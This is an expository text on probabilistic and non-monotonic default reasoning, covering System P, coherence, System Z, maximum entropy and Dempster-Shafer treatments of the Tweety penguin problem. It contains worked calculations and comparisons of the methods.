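The same test decides entailment, because a consistent set entails "if A, normally B" exactly when adding "if A, normally not B" makes it inconsistent. For example, the penguin rules entail that penguins that are birds normally don't fly. To show this, we add the opposite rule, "penguins that are birds normally fly", and consider the three rules about penguins. Any world that fits one of them must contain a penguin. If the penguin isn't a bird, it breaks "penguins are birds". If it is a bird, it breaks one of the other two rules, whether it flies or not. The three rules therefore tolerate none of their own members, so the enlarged set is inconsistent.

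### The rules of System P

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor arrived at System P without using probabilities. It has six rules:

- Reflexivity: if A, normally A.
- Left logical equivalence: an equivalent sentence can replace the antecedent.
- Right weakening: if A, normally B, and B logically implies C, then if A, normally C.
- And: if A normally brings B and normally brings C, it normally brings both.
- Or: if A normally brings C, and B normally brings C, then "A or B" normally brings C.
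- Cautious monotonicity: if A normally brings B and normally brings C, then "A and B" normally brings C.

A seventh, cut, follows from these. If A normally brings B, and "A and B" normally brings C, then A normally brings C.

Each rule is valid in Adams's sense. For And, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, as in Adams and Levine's theorem, so premises with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ = ε/2, give a conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε. The rules are also enough to derive everything that a finite set of defaults entails.

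In *A Probabilistic Approach to Default Reasoning*, Rašković, Ognjanović and Marković replace Adams's limit with infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. A default holds if its conditional probability is infinitely close to 1. For finite sets of defaults this gives exactly System P, but infinite sets can behave differently, depending on which numbers are allowed as probabilities. An example is an infinite series of sentences p₀, p₁, p₂, … in which each normally implies the next, and each after the first normally implies that the one before it is false. Each sentence must then be infinitely less probable than the next. Their probabilities are built from a single infinitesimal, and no positive number built this way is small enough for p₀. So p₀ has probability 0, and every default with p₀ as its premise holds, including some that System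 P cannot derive.

System P leaves out three inferences that are valid for plain conditional sentences. An aviary with 990 birds that fly, 10 penguins that don't, and a tortoise provides a counterexample to each.

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the antecedent | Birds fly: 0.99 | Birds that are penguins fly: 0 |
| Contraposition | Birds fly: 0.99 | Animals that don't fly aren't birds: 1/11 |
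| Chaining | Penguins are birds: 1. Birds fly: 0.99 | Penguins fly: 0 |

Adding more flying birds would bring the probabilities of the premises arbitrarily close to 1 but would not change any of the conclusions, which concern only penguins and animals that don't fly.

Cautious monotonicity and cut are restricted forms of strengthening the antecedent and chaining that remain valid for defaults. Cautious monotonicity lets you add B to the antecedent A only if A normally implies B. Birds are not normally penguins, so you cannot use it to infer "penguins fly" from "birds fly". Cut lets you conclude that penguins fly because they are birds only if penguins that are birds normally fly.

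Adams's logic is therefore non-monotonic in the facts about a case. You can conclude that Tweety flies from "Tweety is a bird", but not from "Tweety is a bird and a penguin". The logic is monotonic in the rules, however, for the same reason that probabilistic entailment is. Everything that followed from a set of defaults still follows when you add more, as long as the enlarged set is consistent.

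### Why Tweety does not fly

The penguin example now takes one line of algebra:

P(flies | penguin and bird) ≤ P(flies and penguin) / P(penguin and bird) = P(flies | penguin) / P(bird | penguin)

If a penguin has probability at least 1 − ε of not flying and probability at least 1 − ε of being a bird, then the probability that something flies, given that it is both a penguin and a bird, is at most ε / (1 − ε). This bound is about 0.0101 for ε = 0.01 and 0.11 for ε = 0.1. If all penguins are birds, the denominator is 1 and the bound is ε, the maximum probability that a penguin flies.

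The shortfall of the other default, ε2, does not appear anywhere. Even if "birds normally fly" were a thousand times more reliable than "penguins normally do not fly", we would still conclude that Tweety does not fly. This conclusion depends on the rule that penguins are birds, which makes "bird" almost redundant once we know "penguin". If we reverse that rule, so that birds are penguins, the same algebra gives a probability of at most ε2 that an animal of both kinds does not fly. If no rule connects the two classes, neither conclusion follows. This is the case for Dick, the Quaker and Republican, because all of the people who are both might be pacifists, or none of them might be.

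The rules also limit how common penguins can be. At least 1 − ε1 of penguins are birds that don't fly, and at most ε2 of birds don't fly, so penguins make up at most ε2 / (1 − ε1) of birds. With ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.05, that is about 5 per cent. Tweety can still be a penguin, because we condition on that fact, whereas the same rules written as plain conditional sentences would make it impossible.

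### Guarantees at ordinary probabilities

The defaults people use in practice don't have probabilities infinitely close to 1. Gilio calculated the exact lower bound on the probability of each rule's conclusion when its premises have probabilities of at least x and y. For cautious monotonicity, x is the minimum probability of the default whose conclusion is kept, and y is that of the default whose conclusion is added to the antecedent.

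| Rule | Guaranteed probability | x = y = 0.9 | x = y = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | x + y − 1 | 0.80 | 0.980 |
| Cautious monotonicity | (x + y − 1) / y | 0.889 | 0.990 |
| Cut | xy | 0.81 | 0.980 |
| Or | xy / (x + y − xy) | 0.818 | 0.980 |

(Where x + y is less than 1, the guarantee for And and for cautious monotonicity is 0.)

The figure for Or is below 0.9 because the two classes can overlap. Suppose nine things are both A and B and have property C, one thing is only A, another is only B, and neither of those two has C. Nine of the ten A's and nine of the ten B's then have C, but only nine of the eleven things in total do, a proportion of 0.818.

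Each inference step may lose only a little probability, but the losses add up. Gilio illustrates this with a party. If Linda comes, the party will be great (probability 0.95) and Steve will come (0.8). If both come, it won't be noisy (0.9). If a party isn't noisy, it won't be great (0.8). When the probabilities are taken to be arbitrarily close to 1, these defaults entail that Linda normally stays away, because a party with her would be both great and quiet. With the actual numbers, the cut rule gives a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 that the party is quiet if Linda comes, and the And rule gives at least 0.95 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.67 that it is both great and quiet. The lower bound for the conclusion that Linda stays away is only 0.47, too low to be of much use.

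Much of that loss comes from applying one rule at a time, because the bounds are exact for a single step but not for a chain of steps. In the party example, at most a fifth of quiet parties are great, so the probability of "great and quiet" is at most 0.2. Given that Linda comes, it is at least 0.67, so she comes with probability at most 0.2 / 0.67 ≈ 0.30 and stays away with probability at least 0.70. A better way to use System P with real numbers is to derive the conclusion symbolically and then use linear programming to compute its bound from all the premises together.

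### Exactly 1 and nearly 1

Giving the defaults a probability of exactly 1 would avoid the need for limits, but it would also force the probability of penguins to 0. The upper bound on the share of birds that are penguins, ε2 / (1 − ε1), becomes 0 when both shortfalls are 0. Nilsson's kind of entailment, extended to conditional probabilities, counts a claim about P(B | A) as satisfied whenever P(A) = 0. The three rules therefore entail every claim about probabilities conditional on being a penguin, including that penguins fly with probability 1 and that they fly with probability 0.

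Allowing exceptions only to the rule about penguins does not prevent a contradiction. In *Nonmonotonic Probabilistic Logics between Model-Theoretic Probabilistic Logic and Probabilistic Logic under Coherence*, Lukasiewicz assumes that birds fly and have legs with probability 1, and that at most 5 per cent of penguins fly. Since penguins are birds, they must also fly with probability 1, which contradicts the 5 per cent limit, so no distribution that satisfies the premises gives penguins a positive probability. The range of probabilities for "penguins fly" is therefore empty, and so is the range for "penguins have legs", even though the premises make no exception for penguins' legs.

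In some of his papers, Adams set P(B | A) to 1 whenever P(A) = 0. *Entailment in Probability of Thresholded Generalizations* (Bamber, 2013), a paper from the 1990s, keeps this convention on the grounds that a class has probability 0 only if it has no members. Gilio sees no clear rationale for the convention. Bamber's reading is reasonable for a counted population, but it does not help with penguins, because that class has members.

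Gilio's alternative goes back to the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti and treats conditional probability as basic, not as a ratio of two other probabilities. Saying that P(B | A) = p means accepting p as a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if A and B are both true and nothing if only A is. If A is false, the bet is off and you get your money back. A set of such prices is coherent if no combination of bets at those prices, bought or sold, is sure to lose. Lukasiewicz (2002), in *Weak Nonmonotonic Probabilistic Logics*, makes explicit that this test counts only outcomes in which at least one of the chosen bets goes ahead.

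Suppose you price the bets "flies, given penguin" and "does not fly, given penguin" at 1 each, and someone sells you both for 2. If the animal isn't a penguin, you get the 2 back. If it is, you collect 1, for a net loss of 1. You lose whenever the bets go ahead, so the prices are incoherent, however improbable penguins are. Ordinary entailment allows both prices because it leaves out cases with probability 0.

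Pricing bets on all three penguin rules at exactly 1 is coherent, because any combination of these bets has an outcome that avoids a loss. If the combination includes the bet that birds fly, that outcome is a flying bird that isn't a penguin, for which this bet breaks even and the others are called off. Otherwise, it is a flightless penguin that is a bird, for which the remaining bets break even. These are the two worlds that passed the consistency test earlier. Gilio states the general result that defaults are consistent in Adams's sense exactly when pricing bets on all of them at 1 is coherent.

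Gilio, Biazzo and colleagues (2002) proved that entailment under coherence generalises System P. When all the premises have probability exactly 1, the conclusions that must also have probability 1 are the defaults that System P derives, and no infinitesimals are needed. They also compared it with ordinary, or model-theoretic, entailment, which yields every conclusion that follows under coherence and more. For example, if eagles are birds and birds fly with probability 1, it follows under ordinary entailment that eagles fly with probability 1, whereas under coherence the probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

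An algorithm that Lukasiewicz describes shows why the conclusion that eagles fly is lost. To answer a question about a class, the algorithm temporarily assumes that the class is empty. It discards every rule whose antecedent could still have positive probability while all the rules hold, and repeats this with the remaining rules until it can discard no more. It then applies ordinary entailment to the rules that are left. For penguins, it discards "birds fly", since there could be birds without penguins, and keeps the rules about penguins, so the contradiction disappears. For eagles, it also discards "birds fly", and no remaining rule implies that eagles fly.

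### What System P cannot infer

As with eagles, System P can't conclude that red birds fly, because all the red birds might be among the exceptions. Most people would expect a red bird to fly, since the rules don't mention colour. System P also can't conclude from "birds normally have wings" that penguins have wings. The first failure involves irrelevant information, and the second involves a subclass that is exceptional in one respect but should be normal in others. For reasons like these, Goldszmidt and colleagues consider epsilon semantics too weak for common-sense reasoning. Withholding these conclusions is justified if a conclusion has to hold in *every* distribution that fits the rules, so any stronger logic must favour some distributions or worlds over others.

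Pearl's System Z does so by ranking the rules with the consistency test. Rules that the whole set tolerates get rank 0. Once these are removed, the rules that the remaining set tolerates get rank 1, and so on. "Birds fly" and "birds have wings" have rank 0, and "penguins do not fly" has rank 1. A world that breaks no rule has rank 0, and any other world ranks one higher than the highest-ranked rule it breaks. A default "if A, normally B" follows if, among the worlds where A is true, B is true in all those with the lowest rank.

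It now follows that red birds normally fly, because a red bird that flies violates no rule, while one that doesn't violates a rule of rank 0. In general, System Z satisfies rational monotonicity, which means that if A normally implies B, and A does not normally rule out C, then "A and C" normally implies B. Penguins are a harder case. The table also shows the penalty that maximum entropy, explained below, assigns to each kind.

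| Kind of penguin | Rules broken | Rank in System Z | Cost under maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winged, doesn't fly | Birds fly | 1 | 1 |
| Wingless, doesn't fly | Birds fly, birds have wings | 1 | 2 |
| Winged, flies | Penguins do not fly | 2 | 2 |
| Wingless, flies | Penguins do not fly, birds have wings | 2 | 3 |

System Z lets us infer that penguins don't fly, but not whether they have wings. A world's rank depends only on the most serious rule broken in it, so once a penguin has broken "birds fly", also breaking "birds have wings" doesn't change the rank.

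Bamber's paper gives these rankings a probabilistic justification. In a thresholded generalisation of strength k, the exceptions to a rule make up at most about δᵏ of the cases, where δ is small and "about" means up to an unknown constant factor. If δ is 0.01, a rule of strength 1 has exceptions in at most roughly one case in a hundred, and a rule of strength 2 in at most roughly one in ten thousand. Bamber distinguishes two kinds of entailment. A conclusion follows with certainty if every distribution that satisfies the premises also satisfies the conclusion. This is the same as Adams's entailment when the conclusion is no stronger than the weakest premise, but a conclusion can be stronger than that. For example, if your car fails to start on one morning in a hundred, and there is no bus on one in a hundred of those mornings, you are stranded about once in ten thousand mornings.

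A conclusion follows *in probability* if it holds in nearly every distribution that satisfies the premises, counting all of these distributions as equally likely. This kind of entailment is non-monotonic even in the rules, and Bamber proves that it is practically identical to System Z⁺, a version of System Z whose rules have different strengths. It lets us infer that red birds fly from the rule that birds fly. In a distribution drawn at random, red birds are usually a sizeable share of all birds. Birds that don't fly are a tiny share, so they can make up only a small part of the red ones.

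The same reasoning explains why we can't infer that penguins have wings from the rule that birds do. Under the rules, penguins and wingless birds each make up a proportion of about δ among birds, so a large part of the penguins might be wingless. If "birds have wings" had strength 2, wingless birds would be far rarer than penguins, and it would follow that penguins have wings. Strengths can also settle conflicts that System P leaves open. If the rule that Quakers are pacifists has strength 2 and the rule that Republicans are not has strength 1, then Quaker Republicans are normally pacifists, but if the strengths are equal, neither conclusion follows.

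Bamber shows that the draw need not be exactly uniform, provided that its density stays between two positive limits. One can still object to assuming nearly equal chances, as with Grove and colleagues' defence of maximum entropy. But concluding that red birds fly requires some assumption, and this one is at least explicit.

### Maximum entropy and stronger logics

Goldszmidt and colleagues instead choose a single distribution, the one with the highest entropy among those that satisfy every rule to within ε, and let ε tend to 0. Each rule then has a whole-number weight, and a world's probability is roughly ε raised to the total weight of the rules it breaks. In simple cases, a rule's weight is 1 plus the smallest such total among the worlds that fit it. "Birds fly" and "birds have wings" each have weight 1, because a world can fit either one without breaking any rule. Among the worlds that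 fit "penguins do not fly", the one with the smallest total breaks only "birds fly", so the penguin rule has weight 2.

The penalties for violating defaults add up, so a wingless penguin is now only about ε times as probable as a winged one. Penguins therefore normally have wings. Maximum entropy also restores some contraposition. For example, it implies that animals without wings are normally not birds.

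One weakness of maximum entropy is that its conclusions depend on how the rules are written. Suppose the battery is normally fine and the bulb is normally fine, and you learn that at least one is faulty. With two separate rules, it follows that only one is faulty, because two faults are much less probable than one. With the single rule "the battery and the bulb are normally both fine", this no longer follows, although the two versions are equivalent in System P. Goldszmidt and colleagues suggest that the difference might capture a nuance of ordinary speech. They regard the method's insensitivity to causal information as its main weakness.

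Daniel Lehmann's lexicographic entailment keeps System Z's ranks but counts broken rules. It prefers the world that breaks fewer rules of the highest rank, and compares lower ranks only to settle ties. It therefore prefers a flightless penguin with wings to one without. Lukasiewicz extended System Z and lexicographic entailment to premises with probabilities. In one example, the premises are that ostriches are birds, that birds by default fly and have legs, and that ostriches fly with probability at most 0.05.

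| Conclusion | Ordinary entailment | Coherence (System P) | System Z | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red birds fly | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ostriches fly | no value | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Ostriches have legs | no value | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

The two extended methods differ from ordinary entailment only when the premises force the class in question to have probability zero, a case in which ordinary entailment fails.

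None of these versions lets subclasses inherit a probability such as 0.95. In all of them, as in ordinary entailment, "birds fly with probability at least 0.95" implies nothing about eagles. Lukasiewicz, in *Probabilistic Default Reasoning with Conditional Constraints*, treats such figures as defaults too, so that subclasses inherit them unless this causes a contradiction. If between 90 and 95 per cent of birds fly and at most 5 per cent of penguins do, a bird flies with probability between 0.9 and 0.95. For a penguin the two figures conflict, so only the one for penguins applies. This is close to Grosof's principle for Triton station wagons. Lukasiewicz (2003), in *Nonmonotonic Probabilistic Reasoning under Variable-Strength Inheritance with Overriding*, adds a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly subclasses inherit probabilities, with the cautious logics at one end and the bold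 ones at the other.

The more conclusions a logic draws, the more they depend on how it ranks the rules. Lukasiewicz mentions Oscar, a penguin with metal wings, in a world where things with metal wings normally fly. Neither penguins nor things with metal wings are a subclass of the other, and he argues that whether Oscar flies should be left undecided. Maximum entropy leaves it undecided because the penalties are equal. If Oscar flies, he breaks the penguin rule, which has a penalty of 2, and if he doesn't, he breaks the rules about birds and metal wings, which have a penalty of 1 each. System Z and lexicographic entailment both conclude that he doesn't fly, because they rank the penguin rule above the one about metal wings. They do so only because penguins are exceptional birds, which has nothing to do with metal wings.

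## Rules with exceptions as belief functions

Epsilon semantics treats "birds normally fly" as a conditional probability, and can then use the rule that penguins are birds to conclude that Tweety does not fly. Belief functions assign mass to sets of worlds, and no set of worlds corresponds to a conditional probability. People who built reasoning systems on Dempster-Shafer theory therefore usually wrote "if A, normally B" as the material conditional "not-A or B", gave it a mass equal to the rule's strength, and assigned the remaining mass to the whole frame.

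### A mass on "not-A or B"

A rule of strength 0.95 that birds fly assigns mass 0.95 to "not a bird, or flies" and 0.05 to the whole frame. If we then learn for certain that Tweety is a bird, Dempster conditioning moves the 0.95 to "flies", as we would want.

Pearl acknowledges that the encoding has another merit. If we know all the probabilities in a problem, we can turn each one into masses of this kind, and Dempster's rule will reproduce the ordinary probabilities. For example, suppose Igor's chance of getting into a fight depends on whether he drinks. We put 0.3 on "he drinks" and 0.7 on "he does not drink". We then put 0.6 on "if he drinks, he fights" and 0.4 on "if he drinks, he does not fight", and 0.2 on "if he does not drink, he fights" and 0.8 on "if he does not drink, he does not fight". The combined belief that he fights is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, which equals his probability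 of fighting.

If we don't know how often Igor drinks, the belief that he fights is only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, even though it would be 0.6 if we knew he was drinking and 0.2 if we knew he wasn't.

Smets proposed starting instead from the least committed belief function for which Bel(B | A) equals the strength of the rule. Pearl replies that the same difficulties arise. They must arise for a simple rule, because the least committed way to give B a belief of 0.95 once A is known is to assign a mass of 0.95 to "not-A or B".

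### Chaining, contraposition and reasoning by cases

In classical logic, "if A then B" and "if B then C" entail "if A then C". With masses, the conclusion still follows, but more weakly: its strength is the product of the two rules' strengths. Suppose the rules "if the sprinkler was on, the ground is wet" and "if the ground is wet, it rained" each have strength 0.9. Learning that the sprinkler was on then gives a belief of 0.81 that it rained. Pearl objects that a sprinkler is no evidence of rain, so the two rules together should not support any belief that it rained.

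A plain conditional also works backwards, since "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not-B then not-A". In Pearl's example, intelligent people are normally popular, fat people are normally unpopular, and Joe is fat. If both rules have strength 0.9, the belief that Joe is unpopular is 0.9, which is reasonable. But the belief that he is not intelligent is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, although neither rule links weight to intelligence.

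The 0.81 comes from treating the exceptions to the two rules as independent, which gives a 0.81 chance that neither rule has an exception in Joe's case. In that case, he cannot be both fat and intelligent, because he would have to be both popular and unpopular. In his later rejoinder, Pearl credits Wilson with seeing that it is wrong to assume independent exceptions when rules conflict. He adds that the independence of weight and intelligence is hard to express in a belief function but fairly easy to express in a probability model.

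Pearl's last objection is about reasoning by cases. Suppose one rule says that if A is true, then B is true, with strength 0.9, and another says that if A is false, then B is true, with strength 0.7. Intuitively, the belief in B should be at least 0.7 even if we know nothing about A. The encoding gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which violates the sandwich principle.

More detailed knowledge makes this worse. In an example with invented numbers, Pearl supposes that Jews refrain from eating pork with strength 0.7 and Muslims with strength 0.9. If Joe belongs to one of the two religions, the belief that he refrains is again 0.63. If we replace the figure for Jews with separate figures for four branches of Judaism (0.999, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20), the belief becomes the product of these four figures and 0.9, about 0.058. Dividing the class into subclasses removes nearly all the support, although nothing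 we learned counts against the conclusion.

Wilson (2013) defends the encoding in *Rules, Belief Functions and Default Logic*, a paper from 1990. An expert who gives a rule a strength of 0.9 may have in mind a rule without exceptions, "if A and N, then B", where N is an extra condition that is unknown or too complicated to state, and that holds with probability 0.9. Two chained rules then lead to their conclusion only if both extra conditions hold, and if these are independent, the probability that both hold is the product of their probabilities. Similarly, 0.63 is the probability that we are in a position to know B. When only one of the extra conditions holds, B might be false, because A might have the truth value that the corresponding rule doesn't cover.

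This account of the number is coherent but relies on a strange possibility. The probability of B falls to 0.63 only if A is false whenever only the rule for A works, and true whenever only the rule for not-A works. If the truth of A is independent of which rules work, the probability of B is at least 0.7. The same question of dependence arises with Smets's killer, whose weapon depended on a chooser who might have seen the weapons first.

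Wilson closes by mentioning that we might instead know the probability of the extra condition *given A*, and not its probability in general. He identifies this alternative with the approach of Adams and Pearl. The two probabilities differ for penguins. "Nothing stops this bird from flying" is probable for birds in general but very improbable for penguins, and the usual encoding provides only for the general probability.

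Wilson also shows how to prevent a rule from working backwards. Males typically don't have long beards, but we should not conclude that someone with a long beard is female. He represents such a rule as one that lets us infer B once A is known, but lets us infer nothing from not-B. The rule then no longer casts doubt on Joe's intelligence. But a rule that applies only when its condition is known does not support reasoning by cases. In the example with strengths of 0.9 and 0.7, we know neither A nor not-A, so neither rule applies and the belief in B drops from 0.63 to 0.

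Smets and Hsia (2013), in *Default Reasoning and the Transferable Belief Model*, which also dates from 1990, think the choice between the two sorts of rule depends on the context. If birds fly, bats fly, and Coco is either a bird or a bat, we do want to infer that Coco flies. A modeller who wants that inference but not the one about Joe has to choose between the two sorts for each rule.

### The penguin calculation

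Pearl's best-known example against the encoding comes from his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. Dezert and Smarandache state its premises in *On the Tweety Penguin Triangle Problem*. "Penguins normally do not fly" has weight 1 − ε1, "birds normally fly" has weight 1 − ε2, "penguins are birds" has weight 1, and we know for certain that Tweety is a penguin and a bird.

Given those facts, the penguin rule puts 1 − ε1 on "does not fly" and the bird rule puts 1 − ε2 on "flies". The conflict is (1 − ε1)(1 − ε2), so a mass of ε1 + ε2 − ε1ε2 is left, and rescaling gives

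Bel(fly) = ε1(1 − ε2) / (ε1 + ε2 − ε1ε2)

Bel(not fly) = ε2(1 − ε1) / (ε1 + ε2 − ε1ε2)

The last column of the table gives the probability that a penguin flies when exactly 1 − ε1 of penguins don't.

| ε1 (penguin rule) | ε2 (bird rule) | Bel(fly) | Bel(not fly) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
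| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

In the third row, we can be almost sure that Tweety flies, although 99 per cent of penguins don't. The more reliable the rule about birds is, the more strongly we believe that a penguin flies.

The rule that penguins are birds has no effect on these figures, because it is encoded as a mass of 1 on "not a penguin, or a bird" and we already know that Tweety is a bird. Pearl points out that the result would be the same if birds were a subclass of penguins, in which case people would expect Tweety to fly. In his view, any method that turns each rule into a separate belief function and combines them all in the same way will have this defect.

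### Dependent evidence and unequal exceptions

Deutsch-McLeish replied to Pearl in 1990. Many of the ideas in the first part of her paper were already in her March 1989 manuscript on extreme probabilities, which does not seem to be publicly available. The manuscript's title also mentions certainty factors, the numbers that MYCIN attached to its rules.

Her main argument is that Dempster's rule requires independent evidence, and that the rules about penguins and birds are not independent, because penguins are birds. The probabilistic calculation uses this fact when it replaces "penguin and bird" with "penguin", but Pearl's calculation with belief functions doesn't. On this view, the irrelevance of the rule that penguins are birds shows that Pearl used the method where it doesn't apply.

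A comparison with Hunter's formula supports her. Suppose two pieces of evidence are independent, both given that Tweety flies and given that she doesn't. One gives a probability of 0.01 that she flies, the other gives 0.9999, and the prior is 1/2. The probability that Tweety flies given both is then 0.99, the same as the belief in the third row. The number is absurd for penguins because we know how penguins and birds are related.

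Smets and Hsia make the same diagnosis. With strengths of 0.9 for the bird rule and 0.95 for the penguin rule, Dempster's rule gives 0.31 to "flies", 0.66 to "does not fly" and 0.03 to the frame, where they would expect 0.95 on "does not fly" and 0.05 on the frame. Since every bird is either a penguin or some other bird, they argue, belief about birds should come from belief about those two groups. They give a formula for the case where the groups are distinct pieces of evidence:

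Bel(fly | bird) = Bel(fly | penguin) × Bel(fly | other bird)

But penguins provide no support for flying, so the formula gives a belief of 0 that a bird flies, however much support other birds provide. The same product caused the problem in the pork example. Smets and Hsia add that the two beliefs are related even where the formula doesn't hold, and their diagnosis depends only on that relation.

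Deutsch-McLeish also argues that Pearl's result is less strange than it looks, because it depends on the relative sizes of ε1 and ε2. She suggests ε1 = ε2², since flying penguins are much rarer than birds that don't fly. The formula then becomes

Bel(fly) = ε2(1 − ε2) / (1 + ε2 − ε2²)

which is slightly less than ε2. For ε2 = 0.1, it is 0.083. And if ε2 shrinks to 0, she says, there are no flightless birds left, penguins included, so belief in flying ought to approach 1.

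This defence rests on a confusion between numbers of birds and proportions. If 100 of 10,000 birds are penguins, and only one penguin flies and only one bird of another species doesn't, there are a hundred times as many flightless birds as flying penguins. But ε1 and ε2 are both 0.01, because ε1 is a share of penguins and ε2 is a share of all birds. Dempster's rule then gives a belief of 0.50 that a penguin flies. If we add 990,000 flying birds of other species, ε2 drops to 0.0001 and the belief rises to 0.99, although still only one of the 100 penguins flies. When ε2 shrinks and ε1 stays fixed, penguins become rarer among birds but no more likely to fly.

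### A frame with penguins in it

The more interesting part of Deutsch-McLeish's reply is a new model. She asks which animals the frame {flies, does not fly} describes. The penguin rule's figure describes penguins and the bird rule's figure describes birds, but Pearl's calculation applies both figures to penguins. She therefore splits the frame into four possibilities: flying penguins, non-flying penguins, other flying birds and other non-flying birds.

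The bird rule assigns mass 1 − ε2 to the pair "flying penguin or other flying bird". The penguin rule is negative, so she treats it like the finding against hepatitis in the jaundice case and assigns mass 1 − ε1 to "not a flying penguin". With ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.05, Dempster's rule gives the following results.

| | Not a flying penguin (0.99) | Frame (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flies (0.95)** | other flying bird: 0.9405 | flies: 0.0095 |
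| **Frame (0.05)** | not a flying penguin: 0.0495 | frame: 0.0005 |

There is no conflict, so nothing needs rescaling. The belief that a bird flies is 0.9405 + 0.0095 = 0.95, the same as in the bird rule. "Flying penguin" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.0095 + 0.0005 = 0.01. In general, its interval is from 0 to ε1, whatever ε2 is. Both rules keep their strength, and the interval agrees with the probabilistic answer.

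The combined function can also take in further evidence. If a new report supports "flying penguin" to degree 0.2, belief in a flying penguin rises from 0 to 0.0025, and the belief that the bird flies rises very slightly, from 0.95 to 0.9501. (Deutsch-McLeish has the second figure falling slightly, but her formula leaves out the mass on flying penguins.)

However, "flying penguin" and "flies, given that it is a penguin" are different propositions. The belief function in the table describes a bird of unknown species, and most of its mass, 0.9405, is on the bird not being a penguin. If we learn that the bird is a penguin, Dempster conditioning discards this mass and moves the rest to penguins, which leaves 0.0095 on "flying penguin", 0.0495 on "non-flying penguin" and 0.0005 on the pair. After rescaling, the belief that Tweety flies is 0.0095 / 0.0595 ≈ 0.16, the figure in the first row of Pearl's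 table.

This happens because, among birds, "not a flying penguin" is equivalent to "not a penguin, or does not fly", and "flies" is equivalent to "not a bird, or flies". The new model has the same masses as Pearl's and differs only in that it stops before we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

Deutsch-McLeish knows this, and notes that conditioning before or after combining the rules makes no difference and that one must either accept or reject the step itself. She rejects it for two reasons. First, a belief about birds that comes from statistics implies nothing about how often penguins fly. Second, the fact that we are considering penguins is not evidence about whether they fly, or about other birds, so it should be a vacuous belief function, with all its mass on the frame. She says that putting a mass of 1 on "flying or non-flying penguin" would mean that the evidence supports both and that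 no other birds fly.

The statistical argument is reasonable, because a figure for a class doesn't determine the figure for a subclass, and Dempster's rule treats it as if it did. The other argument depends on what the frame describes. If its members are the possible kinds of one bird, Tweety, then "she is a penguin" rules out the other kinds. It doesn't imply anything about whether those birds fly, and a mass on a pair doesn't favour either member. Deutsch-McLeish offers an alternative wording in which the members are "penguins fly", "other birds fly" and so on, and her worry makes sense under that wording. But penguins and other birds could both fly, so these possibilities are not mutually exclusive and don't form a frame of discernment.

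Rejecting the step also creates a problem. We usually want rules about penguins so that we can apply them to particular penguins, and we can't use a belief function to infer whether Tweety flies if we may not condition it on "penguin". Deutsch-McLeish responds by considering only the subsets that involve penguins when the evidence is about penguins. The belief in "not a flying penguin" is 0.99, but 0.9405 of that is mass on other flying birds, which is no reason to think that a penguin doesn't fly.

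Conditioning also gives good answers in easier cases. If we learn that Tweety is *not* a penguin, the belief that she flies is 0.95. It is also 0.95 if we learn that she is red, because the mass on "flies" covers birds of every colour. System P cannot reach that conclusion about red birds. If statistics about birds imply nothing about penguins, they imply nothing about red birds either, so the argument against conditioning would also rule out these inferences. Pearl similarly says that writing rules as plain conditionals with masses brings the full power of classical logic, including the ability to ignore irrelevant information, but gives up the priority of narrower classes and reasoning by cases.

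### Two unrelated rules in conflict

Deutsch-McLeish extends her model to conflicting rules about two classes, neither of which contains the other. Here, one rule is that a₁ normally implies b, with strength 1 − ε1, and the other is that a₂ normally implies not-b, with strength 1 − ε2. The frame has four members: "a₁ and b", "a₁ and not-b", "a₂ and b" and "a₂ and not-b".

As before, she treats the positive and negative rules differently. The positive rule puts 1 − ε1 on "a₁ and b", while the negative rule puts 1 − ε2 on everything except "a₂ and b". Combining them gives her Theorem 2:

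- "a₁ and b" has a belief of 1 − ε1 and a plausibility of 1.
- "a₂ and b" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of ε1ε2.

To reach a verdict on b itself, she goes back to the small frame {b, not-b} and combines two masses taken from these results. One is 1 − ε1 for b. The other is the belief that "a₂ and b" is false, 1 − ε1ε2, which she now counts as evidence for not-b. Dempster's rule gives her Theorem 3:

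Bel(b) = ε2(1 − ε1) / (1 + ε2 − ε1ε2)

Bel(not-b) = (1 − ε1ε2) / (1 + ε2 − ε1ε2)

The algebra is correct. When both shortfalls are small, belief in b is close to 0 and belief in not-b is close to 1. Deutsch-McLeish presents this as an improvement on applying Dempster's rule directly, where the normalising factor makes the result depend on the ratio of two tiny numbers.

The following tests of her theorem are new calculations, not hers or Pearl's. If ε1 = ε2 = 0.1, the evidence for and against b is equally strong, but her formulas give 0.09 / 1.09 ≈ 0.08 for b and 0.99 / 1.09 ≈ 0.91 against it. If we write c for not-b, the rule favouring b becomes the negative rule, "a₁ normally implies not-c", and the rule against b becomes the positive rule, "a₂ normally implies c". The same method now gives 0.91 to not-c, which is b. Renaming the proposition therefore reverses the result, although the evidence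 is the same.

Changing the strengths of the rules produces equally odd results.

| Strength of the rule for b | Strength of the rule against b | Direct use of Dempster's rule: b, not-b | Theorem 3: b, not-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.08, 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.09, 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90, 0 | 0.47, 0.47 |

In the second row, the rule for b has a thousandth as many exceptions as the competing rule, yet b receives much less belief than not-b. In the last row, b and not-b receive equal belief even though there is no evidence against b. Theorem 3 can never give b more belief than not-b, since 1 − ε1ε2 is never less than ε2 − ε1ε2.

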